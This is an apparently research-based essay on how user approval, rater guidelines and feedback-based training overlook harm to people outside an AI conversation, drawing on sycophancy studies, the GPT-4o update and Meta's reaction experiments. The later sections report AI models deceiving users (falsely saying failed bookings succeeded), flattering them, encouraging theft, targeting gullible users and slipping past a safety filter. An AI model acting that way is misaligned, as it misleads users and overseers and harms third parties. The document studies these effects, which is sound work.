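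Sources that overlap too much are common in medicine. *Dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020) gives the example of death certificates and hospital discharge records, both of which are more likely to include severe cases of cancer. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* notes that the doctors who enter diagnoses in the French hospital database are often also responsible for notifying the other registers. It recommends using at least three sources, because checking whether two are independent requires a third, but it found only one study that had used three.

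*The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021) recalculated one estimate under different assumptions about the overlap between lists. A slight positive dependence between the lists barely changed the estimate, while a stronger one changed it considerably, though by less than a factor of ten. It is difficult to know which case applies. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, which concerns deaths at work in Norway, cites the view that nobody can test the independence assumption directly.

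A developer might apply the method to agents' reports and a survey of agents. Both would cover only what agents had noticed, which in the invented example was 2,000 of the 10,000 cases of harm to applicants. Even if the two sources were independent for those 2,000, the estimate would be about 2,000, a fifth of the true number. The estimate could also be too high if agents who had already reported a case didn't mention it again in the survey, because the overlap between the sources would then be too small. To count harm that agents overlook, the developer needs a source that doesn't depend on them, such as a check of randomly chosen rankings against the applicants' files.

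### Comparing groups of users

Complaint counts can mislead a developer about which group is harmed more, because groups may report harms at different rates. Developers are often more tempted to use the counts for this comparison than to measure harm, since they might hope that under-reporting affects every group alike. Suppose the assistant summarises 100,000 documents each for agents who write to it in their first language and agents who write in their second. It produces 1,000 bad summaries for the first-language agents, who report 5% of them, and 2,000 for the second-language agents, who report 2%. The developer receives 50 complaints from the first group and 40 from the second, and might conclude that the assistant serves second-language agents slightly better, even though it gives them twice as many bad summaries.

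With equal numbers of outputs, the ratio of complaints (0.8) is the ratio of bad summaries (2) multiplied by the ratio of reporting rates (0.4). The developer knows only the 0.8, and collecting more complaints would only measure that misleading ratio more precisely. The Swiss hospital rankings barely changed after correction partly because the researchers assumed equally satisfied patients were equally likely to reply at every hospital. Groups of users may differ much more in how readily they report problems. In the Nepali study, for example, poor people and Dalits seldom complained.

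Reporting rates for different drug reactions can vary widely. The review *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin peels away. Only 4% of 674 episodes had reached the national monitoring programme. At one Australian centre, 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions had a report on file. The countries and reporting systems differed as well as the reactions, but at those rates 100 reports would correspond to 2,500 cases in Canada and about 140 at the Australian centre.

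To compare the two groups of agents fairly, the developer would have to check a random sample of summaries from each. That would measure the rate of bad summaries directly, so the developer would no longer need complaints for the comparison, though they might still reveal kinds of mistakes the checkers hadn't thought to look for.

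## What paid raters and users approve

Unlike the patients who praised staff they depended on, paid raters have no favour to repay and no service to lose, so a rater who thought an assistant had treated the decorator unfairly could freely mark its response down. But the developer chooses what raters see and what question they answer, and both choices tend to leave the decorator out.

### What the instructions cover

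NVIDIA published its instructions to raters with *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open dataset for training models on human preferences. Raters score two responses to a prompt from 1 to 5 for correctness, coherence, complexity of language, length and overall helpfulness, then rank the pair, mainly by helpfulness. A response earns the top mark for helpfulness if it is "completely aligned with the spirit of what the prompt was asking for". None of the scales covers the response's effect on anyone but the user.

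Raters must also skip some prompts, including requests for unsafe content, requests for legal, medical or financial advice, and anything that contains a real person's name or address. Skipping these prompts protects people's privacy, and a developer can deal with dangerous requests in other datasets. But it also removes many of the prompts where the response could affect a particular person who isn't in the conversation. The letting agent's prompt contains the decorator's application, so a rater who followed the rules would discard the prompt without scoring either response.

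If NVIDIA replaced the decorator's details with invented ones, the rater could score the responses, and scoring them for correctness might help protect him. His bank statements would be in the prompt, so "income not verified" would count as incorrect information. This works because he and the agent both want the assistant to read his file correctly. If the agent had instead asked the assistant to put self-employed applicants at the bottom, and it had done so, a rater might skip the request as unethical. If she didn't, the response would deserve high marks for accuracy, clarity and helpfulness.

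Apple gives other people more weight, according to Search Engine Land's *Apple's Preference Ranking Guidelines*, a report on a leaked manual from January 2025. Raters must penalise a response that could harm the user or others, however well it answers the question. The rating software blocks the highest satisfaction score for any response that is even slightly harmful, and the listed harms include discrimination and breaches of privacy. But when raters choose between two responses, Apple suggests they ask which one is less likely to harm an actual user, and which they would rather receive if they had made the request. A rater who has just imagined being a busy letting agent may well prefer the quick, confident ranking.

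Developers can ask raters more directly about harm to outsiders. In its guidelines for people who rate search results, Google (2024) has separate headings for web pages that are harmful to "self or other individuals" and pages harmful to "specified groups". Harm is easier to recognize in web pages, though, because raters can usually see from the page itself that it threatens or insults someone. To see the harm in a ranking of rental applicants, they would have to compare it with the applicants' files.

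Even if a rater thinks of the decorator, the data may not show it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes a typical preference dataset as containing the prompt, the responses and a label for the one the rater preferred. If she rejected a ranking because it was unfair to the decorator, the entry would look the same as if she had rejected it for being too long.

Some developers also collect reasons. NVIDIA asks for a few sentences. OpenAI's *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) pairs contested prompts with explicit criteria that help explain why a crowd preferred one response to another. Raters ranked responses by personal preference and could separately mark a response as unacceptable. In one entry on Hugging Face, about whether people should stop eating beef, the rater called two responses unacceptable for imposing an opinion. A rater could use the same form to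 record that she would personally like a ranking of applicants but thought it unacceptable to treat an applicant that way.

### Whose judgement a rater gives

Developers often leave it unclear whose judgement they want. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. They may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for. They may provide evidence, either about a fact or about what the community thinks. Or they may have authority, as a representative sample of the public whose decisions give the developer a reason to act even if it disagrees. A developer who asks "Which best fits company policy?" wants raters to extend the designers' judgement. One who asks whether most people would find an output offensive wants evidence, and one who asks whether the system should be able to produce it is inviting raters to decide.

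Raters told to judge as the user would are being asked what users want, so a rater who disregards the decorator is doing the job properly. Raters who extend the designers' judgement would protect him only as far as the designers had thought of people like him. A representative panel with real authority would include some tenants and self-employed people, who might object on his behalf, but only if the developer asked them what the assistant ought to do. In a 2025 exercise, OpenAI had participants rank four responses to each prompt by their own preference. A participant who rents could have sided with an applicant, which they could not have done while imitating a letting agent.

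Raters depend on the developer for work, even if they don't depend on the assistant. Coyne notes that a developer can check raters' answers against the designers' own or against one another's, and has to decide whether to drop raters who give too many unexpected answers. A rater who kept marking down helpful responses because they could harm other people might look careless. Nobody seems to have measured how many raters hold back for this reason, but their dependence resembles the reliance that kept some patients quiet.

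### Flattering advice about a quarrel

Advice about personal conflicts offers a good test of what people approve, because the third party is usually the person the user has fallen out with. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 leading models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. They used three sets of prompts:

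| Prompts | Number | Models' endorsement of the user |
|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 3,027 | 48% above the human rate of 39% |
| Reddit posts about a quarrel in which readers had blamed the poster | 2,000 | 51%, against a human rate of zero |
| Statements describing harmful acts, such as faking a supervisor's signature | 6,560 | 47% |

Overall, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This seems to be a difference in percentage points, since a percentage increase can't be calculated from a human rate of zero. If so, the models endorsed about 87% of the actions in the general requests.

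For the general requests and the harmful acts, the rates cover only replies that clearly took a side. A typical model did so on 1,432 of the 6,560 harmful statements, so it openly endorsed about a tenth of the full set, which is still a lot but far less than half.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first, 804 participants imagined being in one of four quarrels in which Reddit readers had blamed the poster. Some read a reply that took their side, and others read one that agreed with the Reddit readers. The replies were either warm or machine-like. In the second, 801 people did the same with only machine-like replies, but the researchers told some of them that a human had written the reply. In the third, 800 people recalled a real quarrel of their own and discussed it over eight rounds with a model that either took their side or did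 not.

Participants answered on seven-point scales. The table gives the estimated effect, in points, of receiving flattering rather than critical advice.

| | Imagined quarrel, tone varied | Imagined quarrel, stated author varied | Real quarrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the advice | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
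| Willingness to ask again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Flattering advice made participants roughly 28%, 21% and 10% less willing to make amends, for example by apologising, in the three experiments. The effect was much smaller when the quarrel was real, perhaps because people had already made up their minds about it. Yet participants rated the flattering advice about 9% to 15% higher for quality. In the first and third experiments, they also trusted its source 6% to 9% more and were 13% more willing to return to it.

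Neither a warm tone nor the stated author significantly changed how much the flattery swayed people's judgement of the quarrel. Participants who thought an AI had written the reply trusted it less, but it influenced them just as much. A label saying "written by AI" would therefore have done little to protect the other person in the quarrel.

Flattering replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view. When participants wrote a letter to that person, 75% of those who had received critical advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery.

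Participants who imagined a quarrel were in much the same position as a rater whom Apple asks to imagine having made the request. They had no real stake, yet they preferred flattery at least as strongly as people discussing their own lives. This suggests that a developer can't get an impartial verdict just by hiring outsiders if it asks them to imagine being the user. But each participant saw only one kind of advice, and a rater who sees a flattering and a critical reply side by side might notice what the flattering one leaves out.

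The experiments measured what people intended to do, but not whether they did it or how the other person fared. Participants also had no opportunity to report the advice as harmful, so the experiments show that people approve of one-sided advice, but not that they would keep quiet about its effects. In the real quarrels, nobody knew who was to blame. Some participants may not have owed an apology, and making them less willing to apologize would not have wronged the other person.

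Without a neutral condition, it is also unclear how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. Critical advice may have made some participants more willing to apologise than they would have been with no advice. Cheng and colleagues considered using neutral replies but found that people often took them as agreement, so an assistant that avoids taking sides may still encourage the user.

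### Approval before and after regret

Sharma and colleagues found a similar preference in users' ratings of Claude conversations, although the harm fell on the user. Approval was above average when a conversation merely risked distorting the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. When users showed signs that the distortion had happened, approval was still above average for beliefs but below average for value judgements and actions.

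The findings don't show that users correct their ratings once harm occurs, because the researchers could recognise distorted judgements and actions only from what users wrote in the same conversation. The signs they looked for included regret, and users who write that they regret taking the assistant's advice will tend to give it a thumbs-down. Users who regretted it a week later, or never, would still count as satisfied.

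The ratings also covered whole conversations, so a user might have been approving of something else the assistant did. The researchers couldn't see how the same user would have rated a more careful answer. But they found the same pattern across topics, so topic alone probably doesn't explain the high approval.

Absent people come up throughout these conversations. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, potentially distorted beliefs were most often about what somebody else was thinking, and distorted value judgements were most often about somebody else's character. Fewer than one conversation in a thousand carried a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs, but about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind.

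Some users had acted on what the assistant told them. One group came to believe in conspiracies against them, and some of these users sent confrontational messages or ended relationships. Most expressed no regret, and these conversations tended to get above-average ratings. Another group sent partners or relatives messages that the assistant had drafted, then wished they hadn't. One wrote that "it wasn't me". These conversations tended to get below-average ratings. The ratings differed because they followed the sender's regret and not the harm to the recipient, who could have been hurt by an unjust accusation in either case.

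A developer's reward model doesn't necessarily favour the responses that users like. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic, which makes Claude, had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. They used it to select from up to 32 responses to each of 360 prompts designed to elicit responses that take over users' judgement. The selected responses were about as likely to do so as responses picked without the reward model, so it didn't markedly favour such responses or screen them out.

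### Users who notice flattery

Some users notice flattery and dislike it. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a ChatGPT forum on Reddit, dating from the second half of 2025. Users had detected flattery by proposing ideas they knew to be bad, rewording a question to see whether the answer changed, or putting the same prompt to another company's chatbot, and some had pretended to be somebody else. Pretending to be the other person could work well for a quarrel. If the model also agrees with the user when she tells the story as her partner would, she learns that its support means very little.

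Noshin and colleagues used word lists to estimate how people felt about flattery, and found negative sentiment in about 9.5% of the discussion and positive sentiment in about 10.0%. Word lists handle sarcasm badly, so a gap this small doesn't show which view was more common. Those in favour often described trauma, isolation or mental illness, and said the model's encouragement had helped them. Critics complained of wasted time, feedback they could no longer trust and encouragement to make bad decisions.

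Most of the quoted complaints were about harms to users themselves. One user did worry about other people, describing how ChatGPT's constant validation could lead someone to pull away from friends who were trying to help. The researchers did not count how often complaints mentioned third parties like these friends. Even a full count would not show how often ordinary users think about them, because a forum attracts users who want to talk about the product and the search terms selected posts with words related to flattery.

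The forum's users seem more alert to flattery than the participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. Those participants rated flattering and critical AI as equally objective, according to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*. The two groups may have been noticing different things. Gushing praise for an ordinary question is easy to notice, but in the research on quarrels, the models rarely told users outright that they were right. When a user described having pretended to a girlfriend for two years to be unemployed, one model replied that this seemed to come from "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics" of the relationship. Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, said users know that models flatter them but not that flattery makes them more self-centred.

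Many forum users who noticed flattery dealt with it themselves. About 8% of the discussion concerned custom instructions for making the model more critical. Other users asked questions without hinting at the answer they wanted, skipped over the compliments or switched to a competitor. None of these remedies requires users to report the problem to the company. They may even make the company's ratings favour flattery more, because users who dislike it leave or see less of it, while those who enjoy it keep rating responses.

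### When raters disagree

Minority users, unlike the decorator, can see the response and might become raters themselves. They may still have little influence if the developer collects several ratings of each response and keeps only the majority's verdict. Suppose a group makes up 10% of all raters, and its members alone recognise that a response is insulting. The developer picks five raters at random. The chance that at least three belong to the group is:

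10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

The group would therefore outvote the other raters on less than 1% of five-person panels, and 59% of panels would include none of its members. A larger panel would be more likely to include someone from the group, but the group would be even less likely to have a majority. On a three-person panel, its chance of a majority is 2.8%, about three times as high as on a panel of five.

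In practice, some of the other raters would probably recognise the insult too. If a fifth of them did, a panel of five would reject the response about 14% of the time. That is a large improvement, but the developer would still record the response as acceptable about 86% of the time, even though every member of the insulted group would object to it.

How often this happens depends on how much groups disagree, which researchers can measure only with far more raters than a developer normally uses. *SimBench* (2025) describes an earlier dataset, DICES-990, in which 173 raters from the United States and India judged the safety of chatbot responses in 990 conversations. Each question received 72 answers on average. With only five answers per question, a developer could not tell disagreement between groups from disagreement between individuals.

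*Whose View of Safety?* (2025) used a large set of image ratings to simulate the usual panels of three to five people. The researchers looked for images that a panel from one demographic group would probably flag as unsafe but a panel of everyone else would pass. These disagreements depended on the kind of content. For example, age made no large difference to judgements of explicit or violent images.

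No group of raters is always stricter than another. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) cites research in which men rated the same responses as less toxic than women did. But Black participants gave responses higher marks for emotional awareness than white participants did, and conservatives gave higher marks than liberals. A developer therefore can't correct for a missing group by making all its raters more cautious. The paper argues that majority votes can mismeasure harm to the people most exposed to it, and recommends preserving disagreement among raters where appropriate.

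Whether a developer should preserve disagreement among raters depends partly on the role Coyne's argument assigns them. If raters are there to imitate the designers, a dissenting minority has probably misunderstood the designers, and the developer can use the majority's answer. If the developer wants to know what the community thinks, the split is part of the answer, so the developer should keep the percentages and may also need to give some groups extra weight.

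Keeping every dissent has a drawback, however, because people often answer questions on which they have no settled opinion. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined two datasets and found that removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Removing them also moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Some apparent minority views may therefore be little more than guesses, and so may some majority views. Asking the same raters again would help to separate guesses from real opinions, since people who object both times probably mean it. The developer would still have to check which raters it was removing, because someone working in her second language might seem inconsistent only because she found the question unclear.

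Consistent disagreement can also disappear when raters compare responses instead of scoring them. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three raters scored AI responses on mental health, including whether the responses kept proper boundaries. One rater, who particularly emphasized cultural context, gave 332 of 360 responses a 2 for boundaries, while another spread scores across 3, 4 and 5. The first rater clearly thought nearly all the responses fell short, but a dataset of comparisons would capture almost none of that opinion, because a rater choosing between two responses that both deserve a 2 can only pick one or call it a tie.

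A self-employed rater who thought every ranking mistreated applicants like the decorator would face the same difficulty. If she had to choose, the developer would record only that she preferred the less unfair ranking. NVIDIA's raters score responses separately before comparing them, but none of their five scales concerns the applicant.

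## What training on approval does to people outside the conversation

A reward based only on the agent's approval leaves out the decorator, but training on it can still change how the assistant treats him, because replies that treat him fairly may take more of her time.

### What happens to the things an objective leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general version of this argument. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and wants more of each, but resources are limited, so the attributes can't all keep increasing together. The person gives a machine an objective that covers only some of the attributes, and the machine increases that objective as far as the resources allow.

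If the machine settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the objective ends up at its lowest possible value. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise something in the objective, and score higher, so it could not yet have reached its best state.

Whether the person ends up worse off overall depends on two more assumptions. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad. (Formally, for every utility level u, the set of states that respect the resource limit and have utility of at least u must be compact, which here means closed and bounded.) Second, at least one missing attribute must be able to fall very low. Then, for any level of utility, optimising any fixed incomplete objective eventually takes the person below it, provided that attribute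 can fall far enough.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the squares of these four quantities can add up to no more than 100. Suppose none of them can fall below zero, and take invented starting values of 2 each for revenue and engagement and about 6.8 each for the other two, for a total of 17.6. If the system's objective covers only revenue and engagement, the total can first rise to 20, when all four quantities equal 5. But the system keeps increasing revenue and engagement until they reach 7.1 each and the other two reach zero, which lowers the total to 14.1. A designer who tracked only revenue and engagement would have seen steady improvement.

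The theorem assumes that every attribute competes for the same resources, which isn't always true of an AI assistant. A model that reads bank statements more accurately may serve the agent and the decorator equally well. The theorem also describes unlimited optimisation, whereas developers stop training at some point and usually penalise a model for changing too much. The theorem therefore shows which way training pushes a model when interests conflict, but not how far.

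Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that, under some further assumptions, a person can gain from the machine by revising the objective at regular intervals. But the person in their model sees the whole state of the world before each revision. A developer who relies on the agent's feedback doesn't see what happened to the decorator, so nothing prompts a revision on his behalf.

### Two replies

A standard formula for idealised training shows how far a limited amount of optimisation can change a model's replies. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) use it in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* to analyse how models learn to agree with users. In this formula, training multiplies each reply's share by exp(reward/t), then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. A smaller t means that training favours high-scoring replies more strongly.

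Suppose the letting agent's assistant gives two kinds of reply equally often. Reply A asks her to check the decorator's bank statements before deciding, and it has approval of 0.80 and harm to others of 0.05, both on scales from 0 to 1. Reply B ranks the applicants straight away, and it has approval of 0.86 and harm of 0.30. If t is 0.02, training on approval multiplies B's share relative to A's by exp(0.06/0.02), or about 20, so B ends up with about 95% of replies. Average approval rises only from 0.83 to 0.86, while average harm rises from 0.175 to 0.288, an increase of about 65%. This can happen even if the agent wants nobody harmed, because a slight preference for the quicker reply is enough.

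The developer could subtract harm from the reward, multiplied by some weight:

| Weight on harm | B's share after training | Average harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 0.288 |
| 1% | 95% | 0.287 |
| 10% | 85% | 0.263 |
| 20% | 62% | 0.206 |
| 24% | 50% | 0.175 |
| 50% | 4% | 0.059 |

Giving harm a weight of 1% has almost no effect. The two replies score equally at a weight of 24%, because B's advantage in approval is 0.06, its extra harm is 0.25, and 0.06/0.25 = 0.24. Even that weight only keeps harm at its original level. The strength of training doesn't change this threshold, but it does change how far the replies' shares shift when the weight is above or below it.

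The result also depends on how common reply B was before training. If B started at only 5% of replies, the same training on approval would take it to 51%. If the model never gave reply B, B's share would stay at 0%, because there would be nothing to multiply.

Shapira and colleagues prove that training increases a trait exactly when, among the model's original replies, the trait is positively correlated with exp(reward/t), which rises with reward. They apply this to agreement with users' false beliefs, but the theorem holds for any trait one can score, including harm to rental applicants. In advice about quarrels, the correlation seems likely to be positive for harm to the other person, because Cheng and colleagues found that people rated advice more highly when it took their side and were then less willing to make amends.

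Training on approval can increase harm even if users like harmful replies less on average. Suppose half of the original replies harm an applicant. The harmless replies all have an approval of 0.80. Of the harmful replies, 90% have an approval of 0.70 and 10% have 0.90, for an average of 0.72. With gentle training (t = 0.1), the harmful share falls from 50% to 38%. Hard training (t = 0.02) strongly favors the replies with 0.90 approval, which are all harmful, so the harmful share rises to 94%. A developer who checked only the averages, or only an early version of the model, would expect training to reduce the harm.

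Real reward models sometimes favour agreeing with a user's mistake and sometimes favour correcting it. Shapira and colleagues took a set of prompts that contained a user's mistaken belief, generated 64 replies to each that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring of several replies, agreement became more common on those prompts and less common on the others. Selecting replies by score can therefore make a model more or less honest, depending on which kind of reply the reward model favours on each prompt.

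### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

The update that made GPT-4o sycophantic is a well-documented case of approval distorting a widely used model. OpenAI combines several reward signals, which cover whether a response is correct, helpful, safe, consistent with OpenAI's written rules and liked by users. The update added a signal based on users' votes, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. According to OpenAI's longer account, each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they seemed to weaken the main reward signal.

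A developer can therefore reduce the influence of a safeguard without deciding to care less about it. If the developer in the two-reply example counted approval twice, the weight on harm would have to double from 24% to 48% to keep the two replies tied.

None of the tests before release tracked sycophancy specifically. OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and so did the A/B test, which drew on votes, preferences between responses and patterns of use. The expert testers sensed that something was slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy and some were more worried about a change in tone and style, so OpenAI gave more weight to users' approval.

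The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. OpenAI monitored early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The updated model may have harmed others besides its users. OpenAI admits that the model fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, both of which may affect a user's partner or colleague. But the company discusses these effects as safety concerns such as mental health and emotional over-reliance, and gives no figures for harm to people other than users.

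OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help a user who comes to regret the model's advice, but it would do little for the decorator, because the agent will probably be as pleased with her tenant in a year as she is now. In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) separate the choice of how long a developer measures well-being from the choice of whose well-being it counts. They argue that optimising for the current user's satisfaction leaves effects on other people mostly invisible, and propose adding constraints for harm to others.

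Users' complaints also helped expose the problem, and OpenAI thanked the people who had spoken up. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news report on the withdrawal, describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger, which it supplied. The user was apparently testing how the model would respond to someone who really was ill, so people do sometimes look for harm to others and publicise it.

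However, the users who complained were presumably not the satisfied ones, who had voted the other way. Sycophancy is also easy to see in a reply, and anyone can test for it with an invented prompt. To discover the decorator's problem, a user would have to compare the ranking with his file.

### Training on reactions at Meta

Meta's experiment on heart reactions isolates the effect of approval better, because Han and colleagues trained three versions of a model that differed only in the weight on the reward for reactions. The weights on helpfulness and safety were 0.7 and 0.3 in all three. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

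| Weight on heart reactions | Heart reactions | Helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Safety scores also fell, by a similar amount in both versions trained on reactions. Users leave a heart on only about one response in a thousand, so the 28% increase amounts to roughly 28 extra hearts per 100,000 responses, but everyone who used the model got the altered replies.

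The rise in "bye" shows how training can increase something that nobody asked for. Users often leave a heart on the last message of a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The most heavily trained version sometimes generated goodbyes repeatedly while the user was still typing. Training could increase harm to third parties in the same way if that harm tended to accompany replies that people like, but it would be much harder to spot than a repeated goodbye.

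Heart reactions increased most in emotional conversations, including those where people sought support with a relationship. Such conversations usually concern someone who isn't there, but the experiment did not measure how the replies treated that person. Han and colleagues describe the new tone as more positive, which could mean the model was kinder about an absent partner or just more encouraging to the user.

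Later work at Meta used reactions more cautiously. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the company's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The goal was to increase engagement, meaning how many people used the characters and how much. The main reward came from trained annotators, who chose the more engaging of two replies. The researchers also built models to predict users' reactions, but found the data noisy. They used only two of these models, which predicted thumbs-up and whether the user would continue the conversation, and only to select training examples.

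Seven of the eight versions that Meta tested after launch increased engagement. With the eighth, people who used the characters used them 2.9% less. The reward model had scored that version's replies higher than its predecessor's 70.7% of the time on prompts from users, but only 43.7% of the time on prompts from Meta's own testers. The researchers concluded that they had optimized too hard for an imperfect reward, and they now aim for a win rate of about 60%. They could see the mistake because it reduced engagement, which they were measuring. If it had harmed users' partners without reducing engagement, the A/B test would not have detected the problem.

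Nie and colleagues ran separate safety checks, but none of the main metrics they list for everyday replies covers people outside the conversation. Those metrics do include preachy tone and unnecessary refusals, and a judge might well find a reply preachy if it reminds a user of her partner's side of an argument.

### Simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) shows what can happen when users reward bad advice. The experiments mostly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model by today's standards. Other language models played the users and rated the model's replies from 1 to 10. After each round, the researchers treated the top-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, and trained the model on both.

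Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the model had to book tickets with a tool that always failed. Simulated users disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In another, it acted as a therapist for people with problems such as gambling, theft or violence, and learned to encourage that behaviour.

Some of the trained model's encouragement would have harmed third parties. One simulated user was a pharmacist who considered stealing medicines from work and selling them to buy lottery tickets. The model called her plan clever and advised her to keep an eye on the inventory so nobody would notice. But the researchers had set up these users to approve of encouragement. Their overall measure also combined theft and violence with drinking and smoking, so it gives no separate rate of harm to other people.

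Even when only 2% of the simulated therapy users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise and encourage them, while behaving well with almost everyone else. It identified them by background notes that described them as gullible. In a follow-up, half of the users rewarded encouragement, and the model learned to pick them out by the only available clue, whether their favourite colour was red or blue. An assistant that remembers its users might similarly learn which letting agents like quick rejections. Average results could hide such targeted behaviour. The sycophancy and toxicity tests that Williams and colleagues tried showed little or no change in most cases.

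*Moloch's Bargain* (2025) comes closer to studying harm to people other than those giving approval. It trained two small models on feedback from simulated audiences for tasks that included election campaigning and social media posts, then used another model to check whether harmful behaviour increased. A misleading campaign speech can affect everyone who lives with the election result, not only the audience that liked it. But these audiences were simulated too, and the tests examined what the models wrote, not its effects on people.

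### Written rules and safety graders

Developers can make the reward account for people outside the conversation. OpenAI, for example, scores responses for safety and for consistency with its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. If the rules require an assistant to treat rental applicants fairly, and a grader applies them, reply B loses points even though the agent likes it. The developer would need to count the grader's score heavily enough to outweigh B's advantage in approval.

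A heavy penalty is not enough if the grader misses some of the harm. Suppose the penalty is so heavy that training eliminates every B reply the grader recognises as harmful, but the grader misses one in ten. Training still multiplies the missed replies by 20 relative to A, so B ends up with about two-thirds of all replies. The grader would have to catch about 95% of B replies to bring B's share down to half, and increasing the penalty would make no difference.

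Williams and colleagues used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. In the booking task, the filter stopped the model being trained from lying about failed bookings, but that model learned to talk users out of booking instead. For instance, it asked whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter often let these conversations through.

The therapy experiment in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* failed for a different reason. The filter caught most of the harmful conversations, yet the model still became harmful. In the paper's online summary, the researchers suggest that the model had learned from conversations too mild for the filter to remove. Slightly worse advice got slightly better ratings, and the model extended that pattern to more harmful advice. By the end of training, the filter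 was rejecting nearly every therapy conversation. Adding general safety examples did not help much either, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data.

A grader can also miss harm because it never scores the relevant prompts. In Han and colleagues' work, the safety reward scored only responses to deliberately adversarial prompts, while the reward for heart reactions scored responses to prompts from ordinary use. A request like the letting agent's would belong with the ordinary prompts, so a weight of 0.3 on safety might not directly protect the decorator. Training on adversarial prompts may still make a model more careful elsewhere, but Han and colleagues did not test whether it protects third parties.

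Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing an unwanted trait while otherwise changing the result as little as possible. In the two-reply example, the penalty takes 0.06 off B's reward. But it works only if the trait can be detected reliably, and the researchers have not tested it in training. A detector for harm to applicants would have to compare each ranking with the applicants' files, which is harder than recognising that a model has agreed with a user.

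Replacing users with AI graders would also lose information. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, compared revisions a model made with and without user feedback. The model fixed significantly more of the targeted problems when it had feedback, but AI judges often failed to recognise the corrected response and preferred a worse one. If the agent did open the decorator's file and told the assistant about his bank statements, her correction might help him more than a grader's score would.

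### Whether anyone has measured the harm

No published study seems to have measured whether training on approval increases harm to third parties. The claim that it does is an inference from the mathematics, what people approve of, and experiments on other effects. It is most plausible when helping the user means disadvantaging someone else, as in a quarrel, and least plausible when both benefit from an accurate answer.

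Han and colleagues' three models differed only in the weight on approval, so they were suitable for a test. Researchers could give such models the same rental applications and count how often each ranked a qualified applicant at the bottom. The count might even fall as the weight on approval rose, because letting agents also dislike mistakes that lose them a good tenant.

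## How to ask users about harm to others

Developers can ask the letting agent what her assistant does to applicants without waiting for that experiment. If they ask whether she is happy with it, she will say yes. A better question depends on why she hasn't reported any harm. An agent who never saw the decorator's bank statements needs a reason to look at them, while one who saw them and kept quiet needs to know what will happen if she speaks up.

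| Why the agent is silent | What the developer could do | Evidence from AI users |
|---|---|---|
| She did not notice | Ask about an event and name the person affected | Used in audits, but not compared with other wordings |
| She did not notice | Show her two outputs side by side | Used in audits, without a control group |
| She discounted the harm | Ask before she benefits | None; the idea comes from research on fairness |
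| She discounted the harm | Ask about other users' experience | Used to collect accounts of chatbot harm, but not compared with direct questions |
| She withheld a report | Separate thanks from reporting | None; the idea comes from research on patients |
| She withheld a report | Promise that reporting will not cost her the service | None |
| She withheld a report | Offer anonymity | One small study using imagined problems |
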